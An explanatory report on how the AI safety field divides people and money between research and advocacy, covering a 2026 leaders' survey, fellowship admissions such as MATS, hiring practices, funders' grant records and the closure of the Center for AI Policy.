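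The eightfold difference probably comes from different definitions of a safety job, since OpenAI could hardly have hired enough safety staff in a few months to account for it. Olson did not separate researchers from advocates, but people in company safety roles mostly study, test and monitor AI systems. If all 200 counted as researchers, the field would have about twelve researchers per advocate instead of ten.

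### What attendees of a 2026 summit wanted

A February 2026 survey gives some evidence that many AI safety leaders do not want ten researchers for every advocate, at least at the margin. This makes their preferences a less likely explanation for such a ratio.

The Summit on Existential Security is an invitation-only meeting for people who work on threats that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The Centre for Effective Altruism runs it. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and many people who work in AI safety came from it. The organisers expected about 160 guests at the 2023 meeting, according to their announcement, *Summit on Existential Security 2023*. Before the 2026 meeting, they asked attendees about their forecasts and priorities, and 59 agreed to share their answers publicly. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk,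 AGI timelines* (2026) reports the results. An AI model wrote most of the summary, and the organisers checked it.

For one question, 58 respondents each chose up to three of 14 areas of work as "most important to direct significantly more resources to". Advocacy was in the top group, along with policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States. Technical safety research ranked tenth, chosen by 15 per cent.

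Technical research ranked low, which is striking because it employs more than half of the field's staff. But its score was less extreme than its ranking. If all 58 people had picked three areas at random, each area would have received about 12 votes, and technical research received about nine. The answers therefore show a lack of enthusiasm for expanding it more than a wish to cut it.

The "policy and governance" option also makes the result hard to use in an argument about research, because it covers both a think-tank paper on licensing AI models and a meeting with a senator's staff. A respondent who wanted more governance papers could have chosen it, as could one who wanted fewer papers and more meetings. The votes for advocacy are clearer evidence that respondents wanted more persuasion.

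The survey's risk ratings suggest another reason technical research ranked low. Respondents rated several risks from −2 (much less effort) to +2 (much more). They most wanted more work on people using AI to seize power, which averaged +0.78, with 43 of the 59 in favour. AI systems taking over against human wishes averaged −0.14, almost entirely because of respondents who expected human-level AI after 2032. Much technical safety research aims to prevent AI systems from taking over, so respondents who were more worried about people seizing power might have ranked that research low without having any view on whether researchers are too reluctant to act.

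### Criticisms of the survey

Critics objected first to the guest list. Jan, who commented on the results, argued that the organisers chose guests partly because they belonged to one cluster of opinion, which made up perhaps 30 per cent of serious thinking about AI risk. Jan said the organisers then recommended memos by prominent members of that cluster, polled the guests, and described the answers as the views of the field's leaders. An organiser accepted that the event selected for a certain outlook but thought the memos had less influence, because many people had probably answered before reading them and attendees' votes soon decided which memos were most prominent.

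The complaint about the memos applies mainly to the risk ratings and less directly to the votes for advocacy, because the memos Jan had in mind promoted work on human seizures of power. The guest list could have affected both. Another commenter named five groups that such a survey should include, among them academic machine-learning researchers, people close to Anthropic, and supporters of PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to developing more powerful AI. An attendee replied that about two and a half of the five were decently represented.

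It is unclear which way this biased the answers. More PauseAI supporters would presumably have added votes for advocacy, and more academics might have added votes for technical research. The organisers acknowledged that people who agree to publish their answers may also differ from those who don't. If the 2026 meeting was about as large as the 2023 organisers had planned, the public answers came from a little over a third of the guests.

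The same commenter questioned whether a group this large could consist of leaders, since only a few people shape the views of each school of thought. An average over 59 guests gives a famous strategist and a junior programme manager the same weight. This matters more for learning what the field's most influential people believe than for learning whether people well inside the field think it should do more advocacy.

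Jan also criticised the wording of the risk ratings. Respondents rated whether the community should direct more or fewer resources to each risk "on the current margin", meaning relative to the present level. Some may have assumed that the total budget would grow and voted for more of nearly everything. Others may have assumed a fixed total, in which more for one risk meant less for another. An average of −0.14 could combine answers based on both interpretations.

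The question about areas of work has a milder version of this problem. Respondents could choose only three areas, which forced them to set priorities, but they weren't asked what should shrink to make room for the increase. One respondent said the answer depended heavily on who was giving the money and how they distributed it. Someone might want a new donor to fund lobbying without wanting an existing research funder to switch to it.

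### What the gap between priorities and staffing can show

Many of the people in the field who answered the survey wanted advocacy to grow substantially. This counts against one defence of the present balance between research and advocacy, that well-informed insiders think it is about right. One can't dismiss these respondents as disappointed applicants or outside campaigners, though some may run organisations that would receive the extra money.

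People who voted for advocacy may want more of it but still want it to remain a small part of the field. If the field doubled its advocates from 79 to 158 and changed nothing else, it would still have about five researchers for every advocate, and many of those voters might be satisfied with that. The survey therefore doesn't show support for Green-Lowe's view that American AI governance should have more advocates than researchers. It also can't show that the original division between research and advocacy was a mistake. Research may have been the best use of people when the field was new, and each additional researcher may add less now that there are hundreds.

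The headcounts are also older than the survey, since both come from 2025 and the survey is from February 2026. An organisation whose leaders changed their minds over the winter would not yet have hired anyone, and advocacy groups have grown since then.

The survey and the headcounts also don't establish the cause. The director of a policy institute might put advocacy first in the survey and then hire two more researchers for several reasons. The institute's main donor may pay only for reports, which would be an incentive effect. The director may have advertised for a lobbyist and received applications only from people who write reports, which would point to selection. Or the director may believe that advocacy is the greater need but that a campaign group would do it better, in which case hiring researchers is a sensible division of labour.

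All of these directors would give the same survey answer and add the same two people to the headcount. One hint is that the attendees broadly agreed in their memos that the field was short of suitable people more than of money. But they were describing AI safety as a whole, and a field can have plenty of money for research while its advocates struggle to raise any. It would help to ask the same leaders whether they tried to hire an advocate in the past year, what they offered to pay, and why any post stayed empty.

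## Training programmes, hiring and career advice

A newcomer who wants to do AI safety research has a clear route. It often starts with an introductory course from BlueDot Impact and continues with ARENA, which teaches machine-learning skills, and SPAR, a remote programme in which experienced researchers supervise beginners. The next step is a full-time fellowship such as MATS, which provides a research mentor and an office in Berkeley or London and may lead to a junior research job. A newcomer who would rather lobby, run an organisation or deal with the press has no such route, and may do best by knowing someone who is hiring.

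### Getting a place

People who choose research can be paid before their first job. MATS gives its fellows $5,000 a month, plus $8,000 a month for computing, housing and meals. But it rejects most applicants. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025) is a first-person account of an unsuccessful MATS application that took 22 hours: four on the general form, 13 on applications to particular mentors, two on a coding test and three on a work test.

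About 2,200 people applied to the summer 2026 MATS programme and about 120 received offers, according to an analysis of its admissions data. For applicants who wanted to do experimental research, the score that decided who reached the final stage was based 50 per cent on research skill, 35 per cent on technical skill and 15 per cent on soft skills. An applicant with full marks for research and technical skill but none for soft skills would score 85 out of 100, while one with full marks for soft skills and half marks for the rest would score 57.5. This weighting is reasonable for choosing people to run experiments, but it would not suit choosing lobbyists.

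Training programmes used to be less competitive. MATS accepted 33 per cent of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3 per cent in summer 2025, or about 7 per cent of those who finished the application, according to its co-lead Ryan Kidd in the discussion of his post *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025). Acceptance rates may have stopped falling. In the discussion of *Should I apply to a 3.5% acceptance rate fellowship?*, one participant guessed that rates across the field had barely changed in two years because programmes had grown as fast as interest in them. Pivotal, the fellowship in the title, grew from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025.

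### How many of the places are for researchers

In 2025 Clay counted more than 20 full-time fellowships in AI safety and knew of only three for people who did not want to be researchers. Those three were also the hardest to get into, each accepting no more than 2 per cent of applicants.

By spring 2026, people who run training programmes expected research fellowships to produce 2,000 to 2,500 fellows that year, most of them technical. They expected roughly seven programmes for other kinds of work to produce about 300 fellows, or about one for every seven or eight research fellows.

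There were also about 15 to 20 fellowships in governance and policy, which probably train a few hundred people a year. Not all of them prepare people for politics. Cambridge ERA:AI, for example, offers two governance tracks and a technical one, and advertises all three to "aspiring researchers". Other programmes place people in government offices, which is much closer to quiet policy work.

Even 2,000 fellows would be nearly twice the roughly 1,100 people McAleese estimated were working in the entire field in 2025. Some fellowships are part-time and some people do more than one, so the number of new people is smaller than the total. In an updated version of *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd wrote that fellowship applications were growing 1.8-fold a year but the number of working researchers only 1.25-fold, which would add 275 people in a year to a field of 1,100. Research may therefore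 not be the easiest career to enter, even though it is the easiest to see from outside.

### Clay's argument

Clay describes three ways in which this emphasis on research training could affect who ends up in other jobs.

Fellowships select people for research skill, and many of those now doing policy work, advocacy or management entered the field as researchers. They are therefore probably using their second-best skill at work. How much is lost depends on how closely the two skills go together. Clay thinks that someone who narrowly misses a research fellowship could easily be in the top 1 per cent at government or advocacy work. He rated his confidence in this part as medium to low.

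Clay also suggests, with medium confidence, that fellowships make people feel they have permission to contribute. A newcomer who sees mainly research programmes may conclude that contributing means doing research, and spend months on applications instead of writing to a campaign group. Clay's last point, made with the same confidence, is about later hiring. He imagines two candidates to manage a team. One went through MATS, became a researcher and was promoted. The other has an MBA and years of management experience at a technology company, and discovered AI safety in mid-career. Clay expects many employers to see the first as more committed to the cause, although MATS was just a step in that person's research career.

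Some careers fit this account. In *The case for AI safety capacity building work* (2026), Asya Bergal, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, collected the career histories of nine people whose work she admires. Five of them now make grants, organise events, produce videos or run training instead of doing research. Three of those five did research fellowships or internships first. Catherine Brewer, for example, did two fellowships before she became a grantmaker. The other two took less formal routes. One of them, Rachel Weinberg, decided that research did not interest her, helped rescue a conference that had lost its venue, and later founded one of her own. Bergal picked successful people, so we can't tell from her examples how many good organisers gave up.

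Clay argues that the field needs other skills more, citing a survey in which 25 leaders in effective altruism rated leadership, policy expertise and media engagement as the most valuable skills to recruit for. The survey appears to come from the 2024 Meta Coordination Forum. *Meta Coordination Forum 2024* (Solar, 2024) describes the event as a meeting of 39 people who lead community-building organisations in effective altruism, which also works on global poverty and animal welfare. People who run such organisations would naturally want managers and communicators. The votes for advocacy at the 2026 summit of AI safety leaders are better evidence for Clay's view, though he wrote before those votes were cast.

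### What employers look for

In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, mostly about technical jobs, and their answers support Clay's point about hiring. Organisations had too few senior people to supervise beginners, so they wanted recruits who could work alone from the start. They put the most trust in having worked with the candidate, or in a recommendation from a colleague whose judgement they knew, ahead of credentials, interviews and even publications.

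Research fellowships provide recommendations as well as training. When MATS surveyed its alumni in 2025, 32 credited the programme with improving their research or technical skills, 30 with strengthening their résumé, 24 with giving them professional connections and 21 with getting them a reference from their mentor, according to an analysis of MATS data. The 123 alumni who responded were probably among the more successful ones, but their answers suggest that a fellowship is valuable partly for the credentials and references it provides. Someone who never wanted to do research has fewer ways to get these.

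Experienced outsiders also describe problems with hiring in AI safety. The interview series that began with *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?* (2026) later covered 18 professionals who were trying to move into the field and had 15 years' experience on average. One went through eight hiring stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Five people involved in hiring described screening questions that tested familiarity with the community, such as which events a candidate had attended.

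Employers also had complaints. One organisation received 670 applications for a single post. Another found that people with impressive operations résumés did surprisingly badly in work trials, while a candidate with a less obvious background did well. Accounts differ on how many applicants are suitable. One manager regularly found at least 20 people per round who looked ready to advance, but people who train generalists say that a non-research vacancy often attracts only zero to five who meet the core requirements. Those requirements include commitment to the mission and knowledge of AI safety as well as competence, so the shortage depends partly on how much employers ask for.

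Employers can have a good reason to set a high bar for how well recruits understand the organisation's strategy. Someone who used to run an AI safety group argued, in a comment on *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?*, that an accountant can do the job without this understanding but a future director needs it. An employer who hires someone without it must either limit that person's chances of promotion or risk putting the wrong person in charge.

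### Replies to Clay

Rohin Shah, the Google DeepMind researcher who had also been sceptical about moving researchers into "buying time", disagreed with Clay in a comment included in *All of Rohin Shah's Comments + Replies*. He thought leadership and strategy probably had the highest status of any role in the safety community, and that government and policy expertise also ranked fairly high. He accepted that management and communications had less status than they deserved, and suspected that technical people consistently underestimate them. He said that much effort already goes into training people for policy, but that nobody trains leaders, mostly because nobody knows how to do it.

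Kidd has the opposite impression. He says researchers get more status than founders, along with better pay and better access to offices and advisers. The two views can be reconciled. Kidd lists many successful founders in research-heavy roles, including Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. Leaders may well have the highest status in the field, but if they earned much of it as researchers, an ambitious newcomer still has a reason to start with research.

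Shah would hire the former researcher if he had to choose between Clay's two imaginary candidates. He had taught technical people to be adequate managers before, but did not believe he could teach the MBA graduate enough about the technical work to set good priorities. A mathematics researcher who had worked in the civil service agreed, and recalled teaching maths to non-technical people at an effective altruism organisation, all of whom dropped out. Shah also doubted that employers demand much proof of commitment. He had hired at least four people who looked less committed to effective altruism than either candidate. He admitted that an unfamiliar résumé is a handicap, and that his team might have missed two or three of the four if the person reading their applications had not recognised what made them stand out.

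This reply is strong for jobs managing researchers but weaker for jobs in politics. MATS interviewed fewer governance employers than technical ones, but those it interviewed complained that many technically strong candidates don't know how Congress differs from the executive branch or how officials make policy. They thought people learn much of this only by working in government. So a researcher may find it easier to become a research manager than a lobbyist. It may also be easier for a lobbyist to gain a working knowledge of AI than for a researcher to build up fifteen years of contacts.

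Another reply, suggested by one of Clay's readers, is that organisations hesitate to take on inexperienced operations staff because someone who mishandles contracts or payroll can do real damage, while poor research usually wastes only a mentor's time. The worry is greater for advocacy, where the damage can spread to other groups. Kidd thinks most new AI safety organisations could do little harm, but counts bad advocacy groups among the few exceptions.

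Shah goes much further in a separate comment, where he finds it plausible that a lot of political action and movement building has had a large negative effect, and is unsure whether he would shut it all down if he could. He has no such doubt about AI safety research as a whole. Shah is a researcher at an AI company, so this may reflect a preference for his own kind of work, but he also gives reasons for his hiring choices that have nothing to do with status or pay. An employer who agreed with him might turn down inexperienced advocates, but the same belief would also be a reason to train advocates properly before they meet a minister, which few programmes do.

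### Where the two careers lead

MATS reports that 80 per cent of the alumni who finished before 2025 work in AI safety or security, and that 10 per cent co-founded start-ups that are still active. It also says that more than 200 work at places such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute and RAND. Clay tallied several fellowships and also got a figure of around 80 per cent, though he gave reasons to distrust it.

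*MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) reported that 78 per cent of 72 respondents were working on alignment. Only 46 per cent of alumni responded, however, and people with good news are more likely to answer such surveys. If none of the other alumni were working on alignment, the share of all alumni doing so would be 36 per cent. These figures also don't show how many fellows would have found similar jobs without the fellowship.

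Companies offer researchers an especially direct route from training into a job. Anthropic hired more than 40 per cent of its fellowship's first cohort full-time. Technical people can also leave AI safety altogether. Neel Nanda, now at Google DeepMind, told Bergal that he had nearly accepted a job at the trading firm Jane Street before he tried a year of AI safety internships. Someone with that alternative can take a risk on research because they have another career to fall back on.

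Advocates have fewer similar jobs to move to than researchers do, because few organisations in the field employ them. Green-Lowe expected that his staff would have to leave the field. AI companies hire policy and communications staff, but someone who has campaigned for tight limits on those companies may not want such a job or be offered one. Universities reward papers, and MATS fellows have co-authored more than 200. A campaigner who spent the same years meeting legislators would have little to put on an academic CV.

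Government is the exception, because governance employers say they lack people who know how a legislature works. An advocate may have that knowledge when a published researcher does not. Either can still be ruled out, since some public posts require citizenship, a security clearance or a particular degree, and many require living in Washington or Brussels.

Pay probably favours researchers too, although the evidence is mostly people's impressions. Most people who run university AI safety groups aim to become researchers, even though they seem well suited to organising work. They usually study computer science, and technical jobs tend to pay more. Running an AI safety organisation often brings no more reward than research, despite the added risk and responsibility. A critic in the discussion of *AI safety undervalues founders* described industry jobs in machine learning as among the best paid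 and most prestigious in the world. That description applies to research at companies, and much less to research at a small nonprofit.

Junior research jobs may also be becoming less secure. Organisations told MATS they expected to need fewer junior people for technical work within two to five years, because AI systems would do more of it. They expected judgement, strategy and dealing with people to become more valuable. MATS has not formally checked how accurate its similar 2024 report was. If the forecast is right, newcomers who choose research for its security may lose that security before they become senior.

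### The case for building the field

Bergal wants more people to do capacity building, Coefficient Giving's term for running courses, university groups, conferences and other projects that bring people into the field. She argues that many of the next people hired by organisations such as Redwood Research, METR and Anthropic's safety teams would do more good by starting or joining such projects. She reasons that a person who persuades one equally talented friend to work on AI safety for life nearly doubles their own contribution.

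The argument is weakest on whether anyone can reliably change other people's careers. Bergal's main evidence is a 2023 Open Philanthropy survey in which 329 people named the four biggest influences on their careers. Sixty per cent included a programme or organisation that her team was funding. University groups came first, at 25 per cent, followed by 80,000 Hours at 20 per cent. Bergal acknowledges that some respondents came through those organisations and that all knew who was running the survey. Her team also gave more than $150 million to this kind of work in 2025, so she has a clear interest in its success.

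Her complaint counts against the idea that people simply follow the grants. The field's largest funder wants to pay for this work, and Bergal says that its staff are more excited about it than the people who could do it. A reader suggested that people feel it is "not a real career" and worry that they could not return to their old one if they failed. The reader thought this fear mostly mistaken, but proposed that Coefficient Giving insure people against it by promising $2,000 to $5,000 a month for up to five years to anyone who tried, failed and could not find another decent job. If the reader is right, job security matters more here than the supply of grants. Hobbhahn's experience is consistent with this. He told Bergal that a personal grant settled his worries about money and a stable career and left him with no excuse not to start, though his grant was for research.

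More capacity building would not necessarily produce more advocates. MATS is one of the largest recipients of money from Bergal's team, and most of its fellows become researchers. Bergal would also like workshops for policymakers and journalists, which are closer to advocacy. But the field could follow much of her advice and researchers could still become an even larger majority.

Kidd makes a related case for people who start organisations, and explains their scarcity partly by temperament. He thinks the sceptical, cautious and theoretical people who worry most about AI seldom launch companies. He gives no figures, calls the post "a lot of hot takes" and declares his interest as a founder. A critic in the comments agreed that more people should start organisations, but wanted founders who had already shown through public writing that they understood the problem. The critic said MATS itself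 suffered because almost nobody on its staff was a great researcher. This preference for researchers as leaders was deliberate: the critic argued that a nonprofit depends heavily on its leader's understanding of the problem because there is no market pressure to weed out bad ideas.

They also disagreed about whether MATS's standards had risen. Kidd pointed to better coding scores, mentor ratings and job placements. The critic thought participants had become worse, citing how many could no longer explain why AI might threaten human survival. Both could be right, since a programme that selects more strictly for technical skill may admit better engineers who care less about strategy.

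### What newcomers hear now

Training programmes have begun to respond. Segerie's ML4Good created a non-technical course on governance. MATS now describes its purpose as training "researchers and founders", and has added a track for people who want to start organisations or build up the field. In one MATS stream, *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, fellows investigate grants with a working grantmaker. Kairos and Constellation, which both run programmes for newcomers, planned a three-month residency for 15 to 30 generalists in summer 2026. These numbers are small compared with 2,000 research fellows, and few of the places are for advocates.

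Career advice has broadened too. Kidd complained in 2025 that 80,000 Hours featured researchers far more than founders, and that its guide to founding organisations looked like a stub. 80,000 Hours now has a full career review of fieldbuilding, *AI safety fieldbuilding*, and its *Grantmaking for AI safety* rates grantmaking "Recommended" after an in-depth investigation. The grantmaking review also discourages people who like to "curl up with a problem until it's been solved", as many researchers do.

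Yet 80,000 Hours has also suggested that a future grantmaker might start in technical safety and work up to management at an AI company. That path would take even people who want a different job through research first. Coefficient Giving does hire some grantmakers straight from university, and it badly needs more. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post, says a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. In a recent round, Coefficient Giving rejected a mid-career applicant who already worked at a traditional grantmaking foundation. The applicant attributed the rejection to having no visible record in AI safety.

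## What funders have paid for and how they decide

Most publicly traceable AI safety money has gone to research and to training people, and only a small share to advocacy. Nobody knows the exact split, because funders usually sort their grants by cause or programme rather than by type of work, and few publish every grant.

### What the grant records show

Open Philanthropy committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Technical safety grants rose from $46 million to $157 million over the same period, according to Coefficient's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). If the $351 million includes the at least $150 million that Bergal's team gave to capacity building, almost nine-tenths of it went to technical safety and capacity building.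 Coefficient did not give a total for governance or advocacy, and may count some of that work separately.

The largest grants announced in 2026 also went to research. Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research. Epoch AI received $68 million over three years. A funder might not publicise a grant to a lobbying group, so these examples may make the portfolio look more research-heavy than it is.

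Funders' early grants partly explain why they still pay mostly for research and training. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, began funding AI safety in 2015, when the field was tiny, and says it mainly paid for talent pipelines and early research centres. Its first grant to the programme that became MATS was $250,000 in 2019, and the first cohort had five fellows. MATS now trains about 100 people at a time. A funder that keeps supporting its successful early grantees as they grow will keep paying mostly for research and training, even if it no longer prefers them to advocacy.

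The records of three smaller funders are harder to divide:

| Funder | Giving in 2025 | What is known about the type of work |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding | $157 million for technical safety and over $150 million for capacity building; no total for advocacy or quiet policy work |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $34.3 million, about $29.4 million of it for AI | Sorted only by cause; several lobbying groups have received grants |
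| Future of Life Institute | $7.1 million | Eight grants; the institute's own lobbying is extra |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $1.2 million, down from $5–6 million a year until 2024 | No published split; apparently no grants to groups set up mainly to lobby |

The figure for the Survival and Flourishing Fund's AI grants comes from *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), which assigned each of 89 recipients to one or two causes based on their websites. Organisations that clearly worked mainly on AI received $28.2 million. Including every organisation that did some AI work raised the total to $30.6 million, and the figure is the average of the two. This method puts a laboratory that studies AI models and a group that lobbies Congress in the same AI category.

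The Future of Life Institute's largest grants in 2025 were $2.3 million to the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment and $1.95 million to IASEAI, an association for safe and ethical AI. It also gave $1 million to HITRECORD, a media company. The institute is itself an advocacy organisation, so much of its spending on persuasion doesn't appear in its grants. According to Manifund, the institute's one open funding programme pays people who make online content about AI safety. That work would count as advocacy here.

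The Long-Term Future Fund specialised in small grants to individuals and new projects. It closed in August 2026, and its parent, EA Funds, replaced it with the Transformative AI Fund. The departing managers said the closure was partly due to institutional friction over certain grants, including those close to policy.

### Why the grants are hard to classify

Sorting the grants by title would help only a little to separate research from action. In early 2025, Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* listed $5.4 million for an AI governance initiative at Oxford, $3 million in general support for the Centre for the Governance of AI and $2.3 million for Global Shield. Only the Global Shield grant had "advocacy" in its title, but general support can pay for papers, briefings for officials or rent.

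Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington group, combines lobbying with a large in-house research team. It has received large grants from Open Philanthropy for both its 501(c)(3) and its 501(c)(4) work, according to *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors*. Under American tax law, a 501(c)(4) organisation can make lobbying its main activity, but donors can't deduct their gifts. Advocacy funding is hard to count, because money for 501(c)(4)s leaves out public education and the group's total funding includes research.

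Quiet policy work is even harder to find in the records. Horizon, which also received grants on Open Philanthropy's recommendation, places fellows in government offices. An analyst could reasonably label its grants as training, though the fellows then advise politicians. Media projects qualify for Coefficient's capacity-building grants, so that category probably includes some advocacy too.

Public lists also leave out a lot. Coefficient's database showed 189 grants under its main AI fund for 2025, although its chief executive had reported more than 200 for technical safety alone. Manifund found that the $160 million grant to Resolution was still missing as of November 2026. That grant exceeds Coefficient's total spending on technical safety in 2025, so even a careful analyst relying on the database would badly misstate the proportions for 2026.

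Manifund has also built its own database, Trace, which covers $2.8 billion in AI safety funding and more than 4,500 grants since 2003, according to *Announcing Trace*. The database includes rough estimates of unreported giving. For example, only 9 per cent of the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund's estimated $47 million appears as individual grants.

Public grant lists probably omit advocacy grants more often than research grants, because some funders say they may not disclose political giving. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, reports in *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* that its AI team supported American policy advocacy in 2025, but it has not listed any grants to 501(c)(4)s.

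### How much goes to advocacy

In 2025 a former employee of the Center for AI Policy estimated from public lists that less than 2 per cent of reported AI safety grants went to direct advocacy, which mostly means the work of 501(c)(4) groups. After allowing for unreported grants and individual donors, the former employee was 90 per cent confident that the true share was between 1 and 15 per cent. Someone familiar with the funding suggested 2.5 per cent, or $20 million a year based on a guess of $800 million for the whole field.

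These are rough numbers from someone who wanted donors to give more to advocacy, but they are at least the right order of magnitude. Manifund's 2025 estimates for its main list of funders add up to about $566 million, and 2.5 per cent of that is $14 million. The Center for AI Policy needed about $160,000 a year per employee. At that rate, $14 million would pay for 88 advocates and $20 million for 125. For comparison, McAleese counted 79 people in advocacy organisations.

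An activity's share of the money can differ from its share of the people. Advocacy organisations had about 7 per cent of the field's staff in McAleese's count, nearly three times their estimated share of the money. Technical research can need expensive computing power and engineers who could earn high salaries elsewhere. If a lobbyist costs less than a machine-learning researcher, a field could employ equal numbers of each and still spend most of its money on research.

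Funding still leans heavily toward research. At 15 per cent, the top of the former employee's range, advocacy would receive less than a fifth as much as everything else combined. A broader definition of advocacy that included public education and policy briefings would raise its share, but nobody has published a count of grants using that definition.

### The people who judge the grants

Green-Lowe claims that funders' academic backgrounds bias them toward research. To support this, in 2025 he examined the LinkedIn profiles and official biographies of people who evaluated AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy, Longview, the Long-Term Future Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Swiss funder Macroscopic Ventures. Where possible, he looked only at staff who worked on governance grants.

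Green-Lowe counted someone as a political expert if they had worked full-time in politics or government for several years after university, and had some experience of directly persuading people to adopt a political position. Research on AI policy did not count, even at a Washington think tank. He counted unclear cases and people with about two to four years' experience as half an expert each, and people with roughly one year's experience, for example from internships, as 15 per cent of one.

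His research category included anyone whose work mainly involved reading and writing long, abstract documents, as well as a few recent graduates. He also gave half credit for research to the unclear cases and to three people with a little political experience:

| Background | People or posts | Equivalent political experts | Equivalent researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear political expertise | 1 | 1 | 0 |
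| Unclear cases | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Minor political experience | 10 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Mainly academic-style research | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 31 | 5 | 19 |

The result is 3.8 researchers for every political expert. The unclear cases included jobs that Longview had advertised but not yet filled. The ratio would fall to 2.2 if all five were political experts and rise to 8.6 if all five were researchers. In either case, researchers would still outnumber political experts, as Green-Lowe concluded.

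His rules favour that conclusion somewhat. A recent graduate could count as a full researcher without years of research experience, while someone with a year in politics counted as less than a sixth of an expert. He also left out the Survival and Flourishing Fund's anonymous recommenders, whose backgrounds he could not check.

Green-Lowe noticed that the staffing ratio was close to his ratio of researchers to advocates in American AI governance, and took this as a sign that grantmakers fund people like themselves. But his ratio for the field counts employees, not grants, and includes people whose salaries come from other donors. The similarity is also weak evidence of a cause, because a funder that had sincerely decided to support research would hire people who could judge it and end up with the same staff.

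A better test would compare funders, or follow one funder as its staff changed. If grantmakers with political experience recommended funding more advocacy than those without it, given the same applications, that would support Green-Lowe's explanation. Open Philanthropy hired a governance expert in April 2025, shortly after it refused to fund Green-Lowe's organisation, and Longview advertised for an AI policy expert two months later. Green-Lowe thought these steps were too small and too late.

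Coefficient Giving has funded campaigning on other causes, which suggests that it has no general dislike of it. It was the earliest major funder of the YIMBY movement, which campaigns for more housing. Its chief executive recalled that many academics already blamed zoning restrictions for high housing costs, but that there were almost no organisers or advocates. Green-Lowe describes AI governance in much the same way. Coefficient has also funded farm animal groups that helped to put pressure on companies, and it credits that pressure with improving the lives of more than three billion animals.

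Coefficient might act differently on AI than on housing for two plausible reasons. Different people run its AI programmes, and they may be less comfortable with politics, as Green-Lowe suspects. Or they may be less sure which policies would help, and so worry that advocacy could do harm, which is different from preferring research. The housing grants show only that Coefficient sometimes pays for advocacy, not which explanation is right.

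### Informal judgement

Funders sometimes ask outside political experts for advice. Green-Lowe replied that some of these advisers were too junior, including people in their first job in Congress, and that grantmakers could ignore them without consequence. Overruling a manager who is enthusiastic about research might be harder. He sent a draft to all five funders before publication. Several corrected factual errors, but none explained their approach to his satisfaction. One grantmaker warned that public complaints could make it harder to recruit people with political experience.

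He also wanted funders to score proposals against written criteria. He had spent five years helping to run grant competitions for homelessness services across about 30 counties. In those competitions, a housing programme could earn up to eight points for providing the apartments it had promised and up to three for enrolling people in health insurance. A judge who wanted to favour a friend's project would have had to give it a false score, which most people dislike doing.

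Written criteria would make the reasons for a refusal clearer, but they might not help advocacy. His former colleague complained that grantmakers already favour organisations with immediate, concrete outputs, and that advocacy suffers because its effects are diffuse and slow. Scoring applicants on published reports could make this worse, in the way Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts. Scoring them on meetings with legislators might reward organisations for holding many meetings, whether or not those meetings achieved anything.

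Coefficient Giving has moved toward faster decisions. It says a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Twelve days after the first conversation, it approved $10 million toward an institute that will encourage mathematicians to work on AI safety. Requiring fewer approvals gives each grantmaker's judgement more weight. That could help an unusual advocacy project that one well-informed person believes in, but it also leaves fewer people to notice a bias.

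### The closure of the Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy lobbied Congress for binding safety rules on the most advanced AI systems. When it launched in 2023, it announced funding from Lightspeed Grants and private donors. In May 2025 Green-Lowe told readers that the center would have to close within about a month unless they donated.

By his account, the organisation had been easy to fund the year before. Several donors had written six-figure cheques after a half-hour call. Finding a suitable employee took about 80 hours, while raising the money to pay that person took about one. He built up a staff of ten, which cost at least $1.6 million a year. Then funding fell by more than half. With about $150,000 left, the organisation could pay its staff only until the end of May.

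Green-Lowe listed eight unsuccessful requests for funding in 2025, including to Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic, the Long-Term Future Fund and Manifund. Some funders said other projects looked more promising, some said they no longer thought politics was an effective way to promote AI safety, and some said third parties had advised them against funding the organisation. Green-Lowe said none offered a specific criticism of its work. The funders' internal assessments are not public.

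Green-Lowe counted 406 meetings with congressional offices, 46 media appearances and three cases in which an office accepted the organisation's changes to a draft bill. None of the three bills passed, which he blamed on an unusually unproductive Congress. He could not name the offices without breaking their confidence, so donors would have struggled to check what may have been his best evidence of influence.

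His former colleague gave a less flattering account, in which the organisation had hired too quickly, put people in unsuitable jobs and lacked technical expertise. Its staff disagreed about strategy, and two founding members left early. Several people who knew the funders blamed these problems more than any opposition to advocacy, and the former employee came to see them as more important. Nobody consulted for that account thought the organisation had done more harm than good.

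The former employee still thought funders demanded too much of advocacy groups. Some worried that a weak group would use up the limited time officials have for AI safety, or would turn the subject into a partisan fight. The former employee thought meeting one group could instead make an official more interested in hearing from others, and that AI would become a political issue anyway. Both replies are reasonable, but a funder could accept them and still not know whether this group deserved another $1.6 million.

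Grantmakers' backgrounds alone don't easily explain the timing, because the money fell sharply between 2024 and 2025 and those backgrounds can't have changed much in that time. The organisation's reputation had changed, as Green-Lowe acknowledged, and so had the political situation in Washington. But some of the early money had come from private donors, so the large institutions may have been doubtful all along.

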